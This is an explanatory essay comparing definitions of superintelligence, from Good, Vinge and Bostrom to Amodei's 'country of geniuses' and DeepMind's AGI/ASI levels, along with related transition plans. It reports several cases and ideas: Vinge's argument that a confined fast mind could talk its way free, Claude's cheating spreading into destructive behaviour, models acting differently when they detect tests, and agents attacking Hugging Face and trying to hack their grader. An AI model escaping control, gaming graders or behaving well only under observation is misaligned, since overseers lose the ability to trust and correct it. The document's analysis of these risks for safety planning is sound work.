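# What "superintelligence" means in plans for the AI transition, from Bostrom to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter"

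## What did Bostrom mean by superintelligence?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general cognitive domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this general sense in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), and people who write plans for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to systems of very different ability. This confuses arguments about controllability, which is whether people can direct, correct and stop an AI system even if its goals are not what they intended. One person may say a superintelligence would be controllable while picturing a million fast copies of a good engineer, and another may deny it while picturing a single mind as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. If they would agree about each system once it was described, they disagree only because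 they use the word differently, and replacing the word would end the dispute. Otherwise, they are making different predictions about the same system, which no definition can settle.

A few other terms recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI of roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks, although authors set different thresholds. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or people in general intend. A transition plan is a published proposal for how companies or states should get safely from present AI to much more capable AI. In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, divides this risk into two parts: advanced AI might be misaligned, and it might be able to overpower humanity. Only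 the second is directly about the system's capability. The paper calls for preparation beyond alignment. It rejects the view, which it attributes to many people who expect superintelligence, that the outcome depends entirely on alignment: either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or it succeeds and people use AI to solve their remaining problems.

### Good's machine and Vinge's two kinds of superhumanity

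The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so Good inferred that such a machine could design better machines, setting off a runaway process he called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

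Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with the cleverest individual person and set no upper limit. The term therefore covers both a machine that barely meets that standard and whatever the intelligence explosion finally produces. He declined to speculate about the design of the later machines.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two cases that Good had treated together. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. Cleverly rewiring the mind before speeding it up, he suggested, might produce something different.

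Vinge thought that even the weak kind could escape confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and examine their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought lasts about 32 seconds for them. He thought that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. The argument depends heavily on the ratio. If the prisoner thought only ten times faster, the masters would have more than a month to consider each year's worth of advice, and Vinge's conclusion would need more support.

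Vinge also complained that most speculation about superintelligence seemed to assume the weak kind, and his complaint still applies. He wrote that the best guesses about the world after superintelligence would come from thinking about the strong kind.

### Speed

Bostrom's third chapter starts from the general definition, which he called "still quite vague", and splits it into forms, though he granted that the concept could be divided in many other ways. Elsewhere in the book he used a slightly different wording, a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, but either wording excludes a chess program. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, takes the second wording as the official one.

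A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a brain, on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom says that an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the brain's speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over 900 years).

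To such a mind, the physical world would seem nearly still. Bostrom described somebody thinking at 10,000 times normal speed who watches a friend's dropped teacup fall towards the carpet over several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. (A fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter at that speed, not several hours.) He thought a fast mind would prefer to work with digital objects, or through very small machinery, because small parts can move faster than large ones. The speed of light would also constrain it. Light travels roughly a million times faster than a jet, so to a digital agent running a million times faster than a human, a trip round the globe would feel about as long as it does to a human traveller today. Teams of such minds might therefore all want to live in the same building.

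The argument that large speed-ups are possible rests on hardware. Neurons fire at a peak of about 200 times a second, while a 2014 microprocessor ran at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide written for an online reading group on the book, estimates that computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons and that communication between them is about two million times faster.

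These ratios compare parts, and a mind built from faster parts wouldn't necessarily think faster by the same factor. The brain makes up for slow neurons by running somewhat fewer than 100 billion of them at once. A computer that emulates it has to reproduce all that parallel activity, which may use up much of its speed advantage. Bostrom remarked that the brain's computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers when he wrote. The figures do support his claim that the limits are far higher for machines than for brains.

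### Number and organisation

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. People already have some experience with collective intelligence, since firms, academic fields and countries are loose forms of it. They do well on problems that their members can divide into parts, work on in parallel and check separately. Bostrom's examples are building a space shuttle and running a hamburger chain. Adding members, improving them or organising them better can strengthen a collective.

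Bostrom set a high threshold for superintelligence. Neither a 50 per cent rise in world population nor a teaching method that let pupils finish a six-hour school day in four hours would meet it. He defined the threshold relative to the early twenty-first century, because present-day humanity might already come close to qualifying by Pleistocene standards.

To show what would qualify, he imagined MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. If at least one person in 10 billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth's seven quadrillion inhabitants would include at least 700,000 such scientists at any one time. They would develop new ideas and technologies very quickly.

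One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* disputed this, arguing that Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people in 1700, yet today's far larger and better trained population has not produced geniuses in proportion. By the commenter's own count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, which would mean that adding scientists added almost nothing. Others in the thread answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and one, a physicist, described how each experiment on the material graphene had to be much harder than the last. The count is weak evidence because it appears only as a summary in a comment, and both explanations fit it. But the exchange shows that MegaEarth depends on the assumption of a high marginal return to intelligence, meaning how much more gets done when intelligence increases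 and everything else stays the same.

Software would have advantages that MegaEarth's population lacks. Its owners could copy a trained program as often as their hardware allowed, without raising and schooling each copy. The copies could share a single goal, so they would avoid much of the conflict found in human organisations. Bostrom suggested that a billion copies might periodically synchronise their databases, so that each had everything the others had learned in the previous hour. He thought that a collective could become one mind if it were integrated closely enough in this way.

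Bostrom warned against assuming that a superintelligence would be wise. A very large, well-coordinated organisation could invent most kinds of technology and run most kinds of business, and still neglect a danger that destroyed it.

### Quality

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Because nobody has met an intellect smarter than the smartest humans, Bostrom explained the idea by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than human brains. Ants live in large and well-ordered societies, and humans have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively. Yet none of these animals has complex structured language or much capacity for long-term planning, while even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have both. Bostrom concluded that a good deal of the gap comes from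 particular features of human brain architecture, and not from speed, brain size or social organisation. A quality superintelligence would then be at least as far above humans as humans are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

Bostrom also cited neurological cases of people who cannot recognise or hum a simple tune but are otherwise normal. Such cases suggest that some talents need specialised circuitry as well as general brainpower. If so, there may be talents that no human has, because no human has the circuitry, and a machine with one of them might gain as much from it as humans gained from language.

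Bostrom conceded in a note that the animal comparison has a weakness. Even an isolated band of humans inherits language and tools from earlier generations, and possibly from much larger populations, so its members' abilities are partly the product of a collective. It is therefore uncertain how much of the human advantage comes from the individual brain, and so how much a better brain would add.

A more abstract objection is that quality reduces to speed. Anyone with unlimited paper and time can carry out any computation that a machine can, so a supposedly smarter mind would only reach the same answers sooner. Bostrom accepted the mathematics but replied that the relevant measure is what a system can do with finite memory in a reasonable time. A person with an IQ of 85 could learn to execute the steps of a general-purpose computer by hand, but for practical purposes would still not arrive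 independently at the general theory of relativity.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* raises a different difficulty, which is that Bostrom's book uses "intelligence" in three senses: ability at most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans perform, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The essay argues that each step in Bostrom's case for danger needs a different sense. Runaway self-improvement needs intelligence to be a single quantity that can feed back into itself. A machine that is good at hacking, persuasion and scientific research needs the full range of human abilities. A brilliant machine with an absurd goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, is believable only if intelligence means skill at choosing means, because a mind with the full human range would also reflect on its ends.

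In a reply to the essay, one reader pointed out that an AI could improve several abilities at once, and that very learned people have often had terrible aims. Both points seem fair, though they do not show that such improvement would be fast. They also do not undermine the essay's underlying observation that "more intelligent" may not describe improvement along a single dimension, and that anyone whose plan depends on AI passing a certain level needs to state which abilities they mean.

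### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom ranked the forms by what he called their reach. An intellect's direct reach is what it can do with the abilities it already has. Its indirect reach also includes what it could do after developing new abilities or building other machines. Settling other galaxies, for instance, is far outside humanity's direct reach, but people could in principle develop the abilities they would need.

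Bostrom found no definite order for direct reach, because the order depends heavily on how fast the fast mind is and how large or clever the others are. Other things being equal, speed helps most with long chains of sequential steps, and numbers help most with tasks that split into parts or benefit from many perspectives. *Superintelligence 5* goes further and suggests that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective one could do, at least as well. Someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. The collective also has communication overhead.

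Bostrom regarded quality superintelligence as the most capable form "in some vague sense". He doubted that an office building full of hacks could have written the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which was the work of one genius. He expected large groups of lesser minds to fall short too on problems whose parts depend on one another and can't be checked piece by piece. His tentative examples include some scientific breakthroughs and some kinds of strategic thinking. If he was right about strategy, a large population of human-level minds might fail to understand or counter a better mind's plan to take over.

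Bostrom held that the three forms have equal indirect reach. Each could, over time, develop the technology needed to create the others, and so could eventually accomplish anything they could. A fast emulation could put centuries of subjective effort into AI research. MegaEarth's scientists could do the same work in parallel, or integrate more closely until they formed a single mind. A quality superintelligence could design faster hardware and run many copies of itself.

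This claim is weaker than it may appear, because Bostrom put present-day humanity in the same class, supposing that people will eventually create some form of superintelligence. Equal indirect reach is therefore no more a reason to ignore the differences among the three forms than to ignore the difference between any of them and the humans of 2014. He added that the three are much closer to one another than humanity is to them, because any of them could build the others more quickly than people could build the first. The equivalence itself sets no limit on how long "over time" might be.

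The time needed to get from a fast human-like mind to a quality superintelligence could vary widely. Suppose the step would take one able researcher a thousand years of thinking. At 10,000 times human speed, that is about five weeks, and at 100 times it is ten years. If the work also requires laboratory experiments or new chip factories, faster thinking will shorten those steps much less.

Plans for the transition differ over how long this interval will last and what should happen in it. Two labels that are not Bostrom's make the plans easier to compare than his three forms do. Genius-level AI is at or somewhat above the level of the best human experts and runs fast and in many copies, so its advantage comes mainly from speed and number. The AI executive Dario Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" describes such a system. Far-superhuman AI reasons far better than any human,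 whatever its speed or number. Someone who expects years between the two can plan to use genius-level systems for alignment work before anything stronger exists, while someone who expects days needs the safeguards in place beforehand. Bostrom considered rises from human level lasting anywhere from minutes to centuries, and thought an explosive one more likely than a slow one. Even if developers stopped at genius level, a system that escaped control could, given time, build far-superhuman AI itself, since each of Bostrom's forms could eventually create the others.

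## What does "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" describe, and what plan goes with it?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay on the good that advanced AI might do. The phrase sums up what he calls powerful AI, which he defines by six properties. He repeated the definition unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), his essay on the risks, because he thinks any discussion of AI's dangers should begin by specifying the level of AI in question.

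### The six properties

Set beside Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, the properties line up as follows.

| Property | What Amodei requires | Bostrom's form |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | Quality, with a low minimum |
| Interfaces | Everything a person working remotely can use, including video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans | None, though the skill adds to quality |
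| Autonomy | Works alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification as a good employee would | None |
| Physical control | Has no body, but can operate robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer | None |
| Copies and speed | Millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Collective and speed |
| Cooperation | Copies work separately or together as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular tasks | Collective |

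Bostrom's forms of superintelligence describe how well a mind thinks, so they have no counterpart to interfaces, autonomy and physical control, which concern what it can act on. These features matter a good deal to the comparison with a country, because a program that only answered questions could not order materials, direct an experiment or give instructions to staff, all of which Amodei includes.

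Amodei describes copies that think 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, while Bostrom required a speed superintelligence to be faster by several orders of magnitude. A copy running at 10 times human speed falls short of that, but one running at 100 times, which would do a year's thinking in under four days, is a borderline case.

The case for calling it a collective superintelligence is stronger. If a typical Nobel laureate is Newton's equal, which overrates the laureate, a million copies would outnumber the 700,000 great scientists of Bostrom's imaginary MegaEarth, even without counting the copies' speed. They also wouldn't need a large population of less gifted people around them.

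Amodei's definition is least demanding about quality. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch. The best humans already do each of these, though no one person does them all. Someone who was a laureate in biology, a leading mathematician and a fine novelist would notice connections that specialists miss, so breadth alone improves quality somewhat. That improvement is still far smaller than the gap between humans and chimpanzees that Bostrom had in mind.

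However, "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" sets a minimum and no maximum, as I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine did, so it covers both a mind slightly better than a laureate's and one that no laureate could understand. Amodei seems to have the lower end in mind, because the rest of his description compares the AI to employees and collaborating colleagues. The label "genius-level AI" also fits that reading.

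### Copies multiplied by speed

Amodei writes of "millions" of copies, so assuming one million is cautious. At 10 to 100 times human speed, a million copies would do as much thinking as 10 million to 100 million people. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while software doesn't need to rest. Copies that ran continuously would therefore do about 4.2 times as much, equal to the work of 42 million to 420 million full-time workers. The definition mentions the speed of only reading and acting, so the calculation assumes that thinking speeds up by the same amount.

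Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the amount of labour available, which is a poor guide to how soon any particular project will finish. Suppose a project needs 100 years of one person's work, of which 95 years can be divided freely and the other five are a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. A million copies at 10 times human speed would finish the divisible part in about five minutes. The chain would take six months, because only one copy at a time can usefully work on it. The whole project would go about 200 times faster than with one person, although the labour available is 10 million times greater. At 100 times human speed, the chain would take 18 days.

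Amodei thinks many of the most important discoveries in biology are independent of one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. He guesses that powerful AI would increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold, but he gives two reasons to doubt a hundredfold increase: some discoveries depend on others, and experiments take time.

Multiplying by the number of copies also treats them as if they were different people. A million people bring different training and blind spots to a problem, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake. If *n* judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *r*, averaging their judgments is only as good as averaging those of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. With a million copies and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, that comes to about ten. Giving each copy different instructions, information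 or extra training would lower the correlation. The loss is smaller where answers are easy to check, as with a computer program that can be tested, because one copy's success is then enough. It is larger for questions of judgment, such as whether a strategy is wise or a new model is safe.

Amodei also questions the hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check, as people and countries do. He argues that companies use similar training methods, so those methods may fail in the same way everywhere. Cost, he adds, may leave the world with only a few underlying models.

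### Fifty million people

In the January essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a literal country of geniuses appears in about 2027. It has 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". He lists five worries for the adviser: what the country wants, whether terrorists could hire its citizens, whether a dictator or company could use it to seize power, what it would do to the economy, and how the pace of change it caused would unsettle the world. He expects a competent official to call the country perhaps the most serious threat to national security ever.

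The thought experiment sets a higher standard than the definition that precedes it. It describes geniuses "much more capable" than "any" laureate, while the definition requires only being "smarter" than "a" laureate. It also adds statesmanship, the requirement that matters most to whether the country could outmanoeuvre everybody else.

Its figures for speed don't fit together easily. Amodei's definition gives a range of 10 to 100 times human speed, but he also writes, in a single sentence, that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans and that the country can take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Perhaps the copies think hundreds of times faster but spend most of their time waiting for slower software and the physical world, a limit the definition mentions. Or he may have already counted some of the speed in the population of 50 million, which lies within the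 10 to 100 million human-equivalents that a million copies would supply. In that case, adding the ten-to-one advantage counts the speed twice.

Fifty million minds working ten times as fast as humans would do the thinking of 500 million people. At 200 times human speed, they would do the thinking of 10 billion, more than the number of people alive. For anyone who has to supervise such a country, the speed ratio matters more than the total amount of thinking. At ten to one, its citizens would get through a year of planning in five weeks, and human officials might hold several meetings about it in that time. At 300 to one, they would need little more than a day. Vinge's argument about confinement depended on the same ratio. Amodei wanted to persuade policymakers that the situation would be dangerous, and any of these numbers would serve that purpose.

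### Why Amodei avoids "AGI"

In the 2024 essay, Amodei says he dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI" because it lacks the associations with science fiction. Business Insider quotes his complaint that some company leaders talk about the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation, and that it is dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms". ITPro's *I think most people are underestimating how bad the risks could be* also reports his wish to avoid grandiosity, and adds that he published the essay while Anthropic was looking for funding. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he called both AGI and superintelligence "totally meaningless", said they sounded like marketing, and claimed that he never uses them in public.

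That claim is slightly too strong, since the January essay describes a world in which everybody has "a superintelligent genius in their pocket". Others use such language more readily. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), based on an advance reading of the essay, summarised it as a warning about "super-human intelligence". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes Anthropic as "racing to superintelligence". A reader who learns of Amodei's plan from such accounts could reasonably think he means it for a mind far beyond human understanding.

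Amodei's own term, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", is an improvement because anyone can check whether a company runs a million copies of a model and roughly how fast they work. Unfortunately, the definition is least exact about how much better each copy is than a Nobel laureate, and people who disagree about superintelligence often disagree about that.

### The plan for this level

The 2024 essay already included a plan for relations between states, which Amodei called an entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop powerful AI quickly and delay its rivals' access to the necessary equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined. Amodei hoped that rivals would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to compete. The strategy assumes that the coalition can direct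 its own AI, a problem the January essay addresses.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended Amodei's January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. To reduce the risk that AI systems act on harmful goals of their own, Amodei proposes better training, inspection of the models' internal workings, monitoring with public disclosure, and legislation. He thinks such behaviour is possible but not inevitable. In his view, training a model is more like growing something than building it, and developers can't foresee everything that will result.

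One of his examples shows how odd the results can be. Anthropic trained its model, Claude, in environments where it could cheat, and told it not to. Claude cheated anyway, and then began to behave destructively in other ways too, as if it had taken on the character of a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by instead telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the researchers understand the environments. The cheating then no longer spread into general bad behaviour.

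Anthropic's training method follows from that picture. Developers write a constitution, a document of values and principles, and late in training they train the model to follow it in every task. General principles, with the reasons behind them, have replaced earlier rules such as "don't help the user hotwire a car", on the theory that a consistent character will carry over to situations nobody listed. Amodei set a goal for 2026 of training Claude to almost never go against the spirit of the constitution.

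With a country of copies, "almost never" has to mean very rarely. If a million copies each took 1,000 significant actions a day, and only one action in a million broke the constitution, there would be 1,000 breaches a day. Most might be trivial, but a developer would need some way to find the ones that weren't. Amodei also says nobody can be sure the training will still work when a more capable model meets new situations.

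Testing a model before release is one way to check it, but he gives evidence that this is unreliable, since a model that behaves well only during tests would pass. In some of its safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal state so that it treated the situation as real, its behaviour got worse.

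This is the main reason for including interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes and why. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that many of AI's risks come from the models being opaque, because people can't rule out harmful behaviour in a model if they can't see how it works. By January 2026 Anthropic's researchers could identify tens of millions of "features", patterns inside Claude that correspond to ideas a person would recognise, and could change the model's behaviour by activating them. They had also traced some of the circuits that join features into steps of reasoning, and had begun to audit new models for signs of deception before release. Amodei compares interpretability to opening a watch that still keeps good time and finding a part that will break next month. Interpretability would be the most valuable part of the plan if it worked reliably on a genius-level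 system. The traced circuits he gives as examples, such as the one for finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas, are far simpler than the reasoning of such a system.

Monitoring covers models already in use, inside and outside the company. Anthropic publishes what it finds, including in system cards, which accompany each model's release and can run to hundreds of pages. This is meant to let users and rival companies watch for the same faults.

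None of this restrains a company that chooses not to take part, and Amodei expects commercial competition to make it harder for companies to be careful, so he concludes that legislation is necessary. His starting point is transparency laws, which require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety practices. Anthropic supported two such laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which exempt smaller companies. He wanted modest rules first and stricter ones if clearer evidence of danger appeared, because badly designed tests would waste effort and provoke a backlash.

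### Pacing the frontier

By September, Amodei thought that such evidence had appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. The agents sacrificed individual copies for the success of the group and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

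Pacing, as he uses the word, leaves training and technical progress running but gives companies enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders enough time to confirm that they have. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can inspect its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
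- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also spend the time on interpretability,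 testing and running the companies' operations more carefully.

This is in some tension with the older entente strategy, which called for democracies to scale up quickly. The policy writer Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, points out that Amodei now wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China by restricting chips and preventing the copying of models. The two aims are compatible if the restrictions slow China more than pacing slows the United States. But the restrictions also make it harder to win Chinese cooperation, and the essay's proposals for China range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

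Sinha's stronger criticism is that a limit on recursive self-improvement would be hard to verify. Amodei models the limit on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but from the outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators would help because they work inside the building, but only at companies that let them in and tell them the truth. Sinha also notes that these evaluators are invited and contracted by the company they examine, whereas a bank's examiners work for the regulator.

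In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed turning the approach into law. Amodei wrote that a bill should require risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It should also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier generally. He reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but judged that the evaluators had less access than an employee, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

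Amodei still thinks a complete stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes AI can be built safely nor how he would discover that he was wrong. That seems to be the largest gap in the plan, because a developer who intends to stop if AI can't be built safely needs to decide beforehand what evidence would show that.

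Legislation may also arrive too late to matter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

### AI beyond this level

Amodei's September plan gives no new definition of powerful AI and leaves "critical levels of capability" undefined, but the point at which he wants action has moved. In January he named powerful AI as the level that raised concerns for civilisation as a whole. The botnet he warned of in September would need just a more capable version of agents that already existed, and these would have to be better than Nobel laureates only at breaking into computers.

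Amodei is much less specific about minds far above the country of geniuses. His January discussion of how to keep AI under control doesn't define a higher level with its own properties and safeguards. It does describe a way to reach one, since he thought one generation of AI might be building the next by itself within one or two years. He also warned that hidden faults are especially likely to appear as systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they gain many more ways to deceive people. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described progress as a climb from a clever school pupil to a university student and then to professional work, with coding already beyond that. This scale uses human qualifications, so it stops at about the level of the best humans.

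His policy for what comes afterwards is mainly to approach it slowly. In September he wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", and the speed limits he proposed in November have the same purpose. If they worked, the limits would lengthen the period in which people can still understand and test AI, but they would not provide a way to control the AI that came after.

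*The Checklist*, a safety plan organised around Anthropic's AI safety levels, goes further, to a last stage in which AI systems act faster than people can follow, perhaps by methods that people struggle to understand. The plan is to solve the main safety problems before that stage, using earlier AI systems to speed up the research, and to leave whatever remains to automated systems. It therefore depends on a period in which AI is good enough to do safety research and people can still judge the results. Amodei's extra year or two would come before critical capabilities arrive, so human researchers studying weaker models would do much of the work in that time.

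People disagree about whether humans would stay in charge after that. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quotes an Axios report that executives at other companies object to "a common view inside Anthropic" that humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Mowshowitz suspects that the complaint came largely from OpenAI, a competitor. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has denied that there is a silent consensus for handing over control. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies have no agreed plan for superintelligent AI, and that every alternative to handing over control is at least as bad, except not building it.

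## What do other AI companies mean by superintelligence, and what do they propose?

Amodei avoids the word "superintelligence", but researchers at Google DeepMind and the leaders of OpenAI have used it in their forecasts and plans. To define it, DeepMind's researchers first compared AI with individual people, and later with groups the size of a whole research field. OpenAI described superintelligence as far above AGI without saying how far. A million copies of an expert-level system could therefore count as superintelligent by one of these standards but not by another.

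### Better than every individual

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades AI systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English. Generality is the range of non-physical tasks the system can do that well, including learning new ones. A system that does a single task can reach a high level of performance long before a general system does.

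| Level | Minimum performance | A single-task system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue |
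| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

To reach a level, a general system must meet that level's minimum on most cognitive tasks. A general system at the fifth level is artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as one that "outperforms 100% of humans". The definition sets no margin, so a machine slightly better than the best human in each field would qualify, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine had to far surpass the cleverest person. Morris and colleagues suggest that ASI might also have skills that no person has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Those skills would be closer to Bostrom's quality superintelligence, but a system could reach the fifth level without them.

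A single copy of the powerful AI in Amodei's "country of geniuses" would be near the boundary between the fourth and fifth levels, making it superintelligent or very nearly so by this standard. A Nobel laureate in chemistry is well above the 99th percentile of trained chemists, so a system smarter than a laureate in most fields easily clears the fourth level. To reach the fifth, it would also have to beat the best living person in each field, which Amodei's definition doesn't quite require.

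Morris and colleagues chose not to propose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring systems. They left open which tasks it should contain, what share of them a system must pass, and whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 per cent. Allowing tools could decide the result, because a chemist with a good AI assistant is harder to beat than one without. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, because it takes only one task that people can typically do and the system can't.

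Along with the levels, Morris and colleagues proposed matching each system's independence to its risks. They expected the most extreme risks to appear at the top two levels, partly because an AI that outperforms its operators might deceive them. But they treated autonomy as a separate choice, with its own scale from no AI at all to a fully independent agent. A company could still use a highly capable system only as a consultant that answers when somebody asks. This advice would apply to present AI as well as to superintelligence. It doesn't explain how companies or states should get from one level to the next.

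### Better than a research field

Three years later, *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by DeepMind researchers, set a higher standard. First published in June 2026 and revised since, it defines ASI as a system that "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives" on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers, so the change from comparing AI with individuals to comparing it with groups is not simply a disagreement between two teams.

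One reason for the change is that a single AI system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, as chatbots already do, and it is hard to say whether that is one mind or many. Comparing the system with a group avoids having to decide. Genewein and colleagues compare it with the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the entire human population, could hypothetically achieve. If one brilliant member working alone would get the best result, the system has to beat that result.

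Comparing an ASI with humans is difficult because people with better tools can do more. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues therefore require an ASI to reliably outperform at least tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people working on one problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. That group would be about as large as a specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI must also be faster than the group, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

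This is lower than Bostrom's threshold for a collective superintelligence, which had to vastly exceed every existing cognitive system, including science as a whole. It is also lower than the threshold in another definition that Genewein and colleagues considered, which counts a system as an ASI once it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. That threshold could be far higher, because people might still add something useful to a very capable AI. They also thought this definition would be misleading, because even if people could add nothing to an ASI's reasoning, they would still be needed to direct it towards results they found worthwhile.

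They use AGI for a system below ASI, at roughly the level of the median human. A system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, without exceeding them, falls between AGI and ASI. They grant that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they don't divide this middle range further because their report doesn't require it. Plans for the transition require a finer division, since much of what Amodei and others propose would happen within this range.

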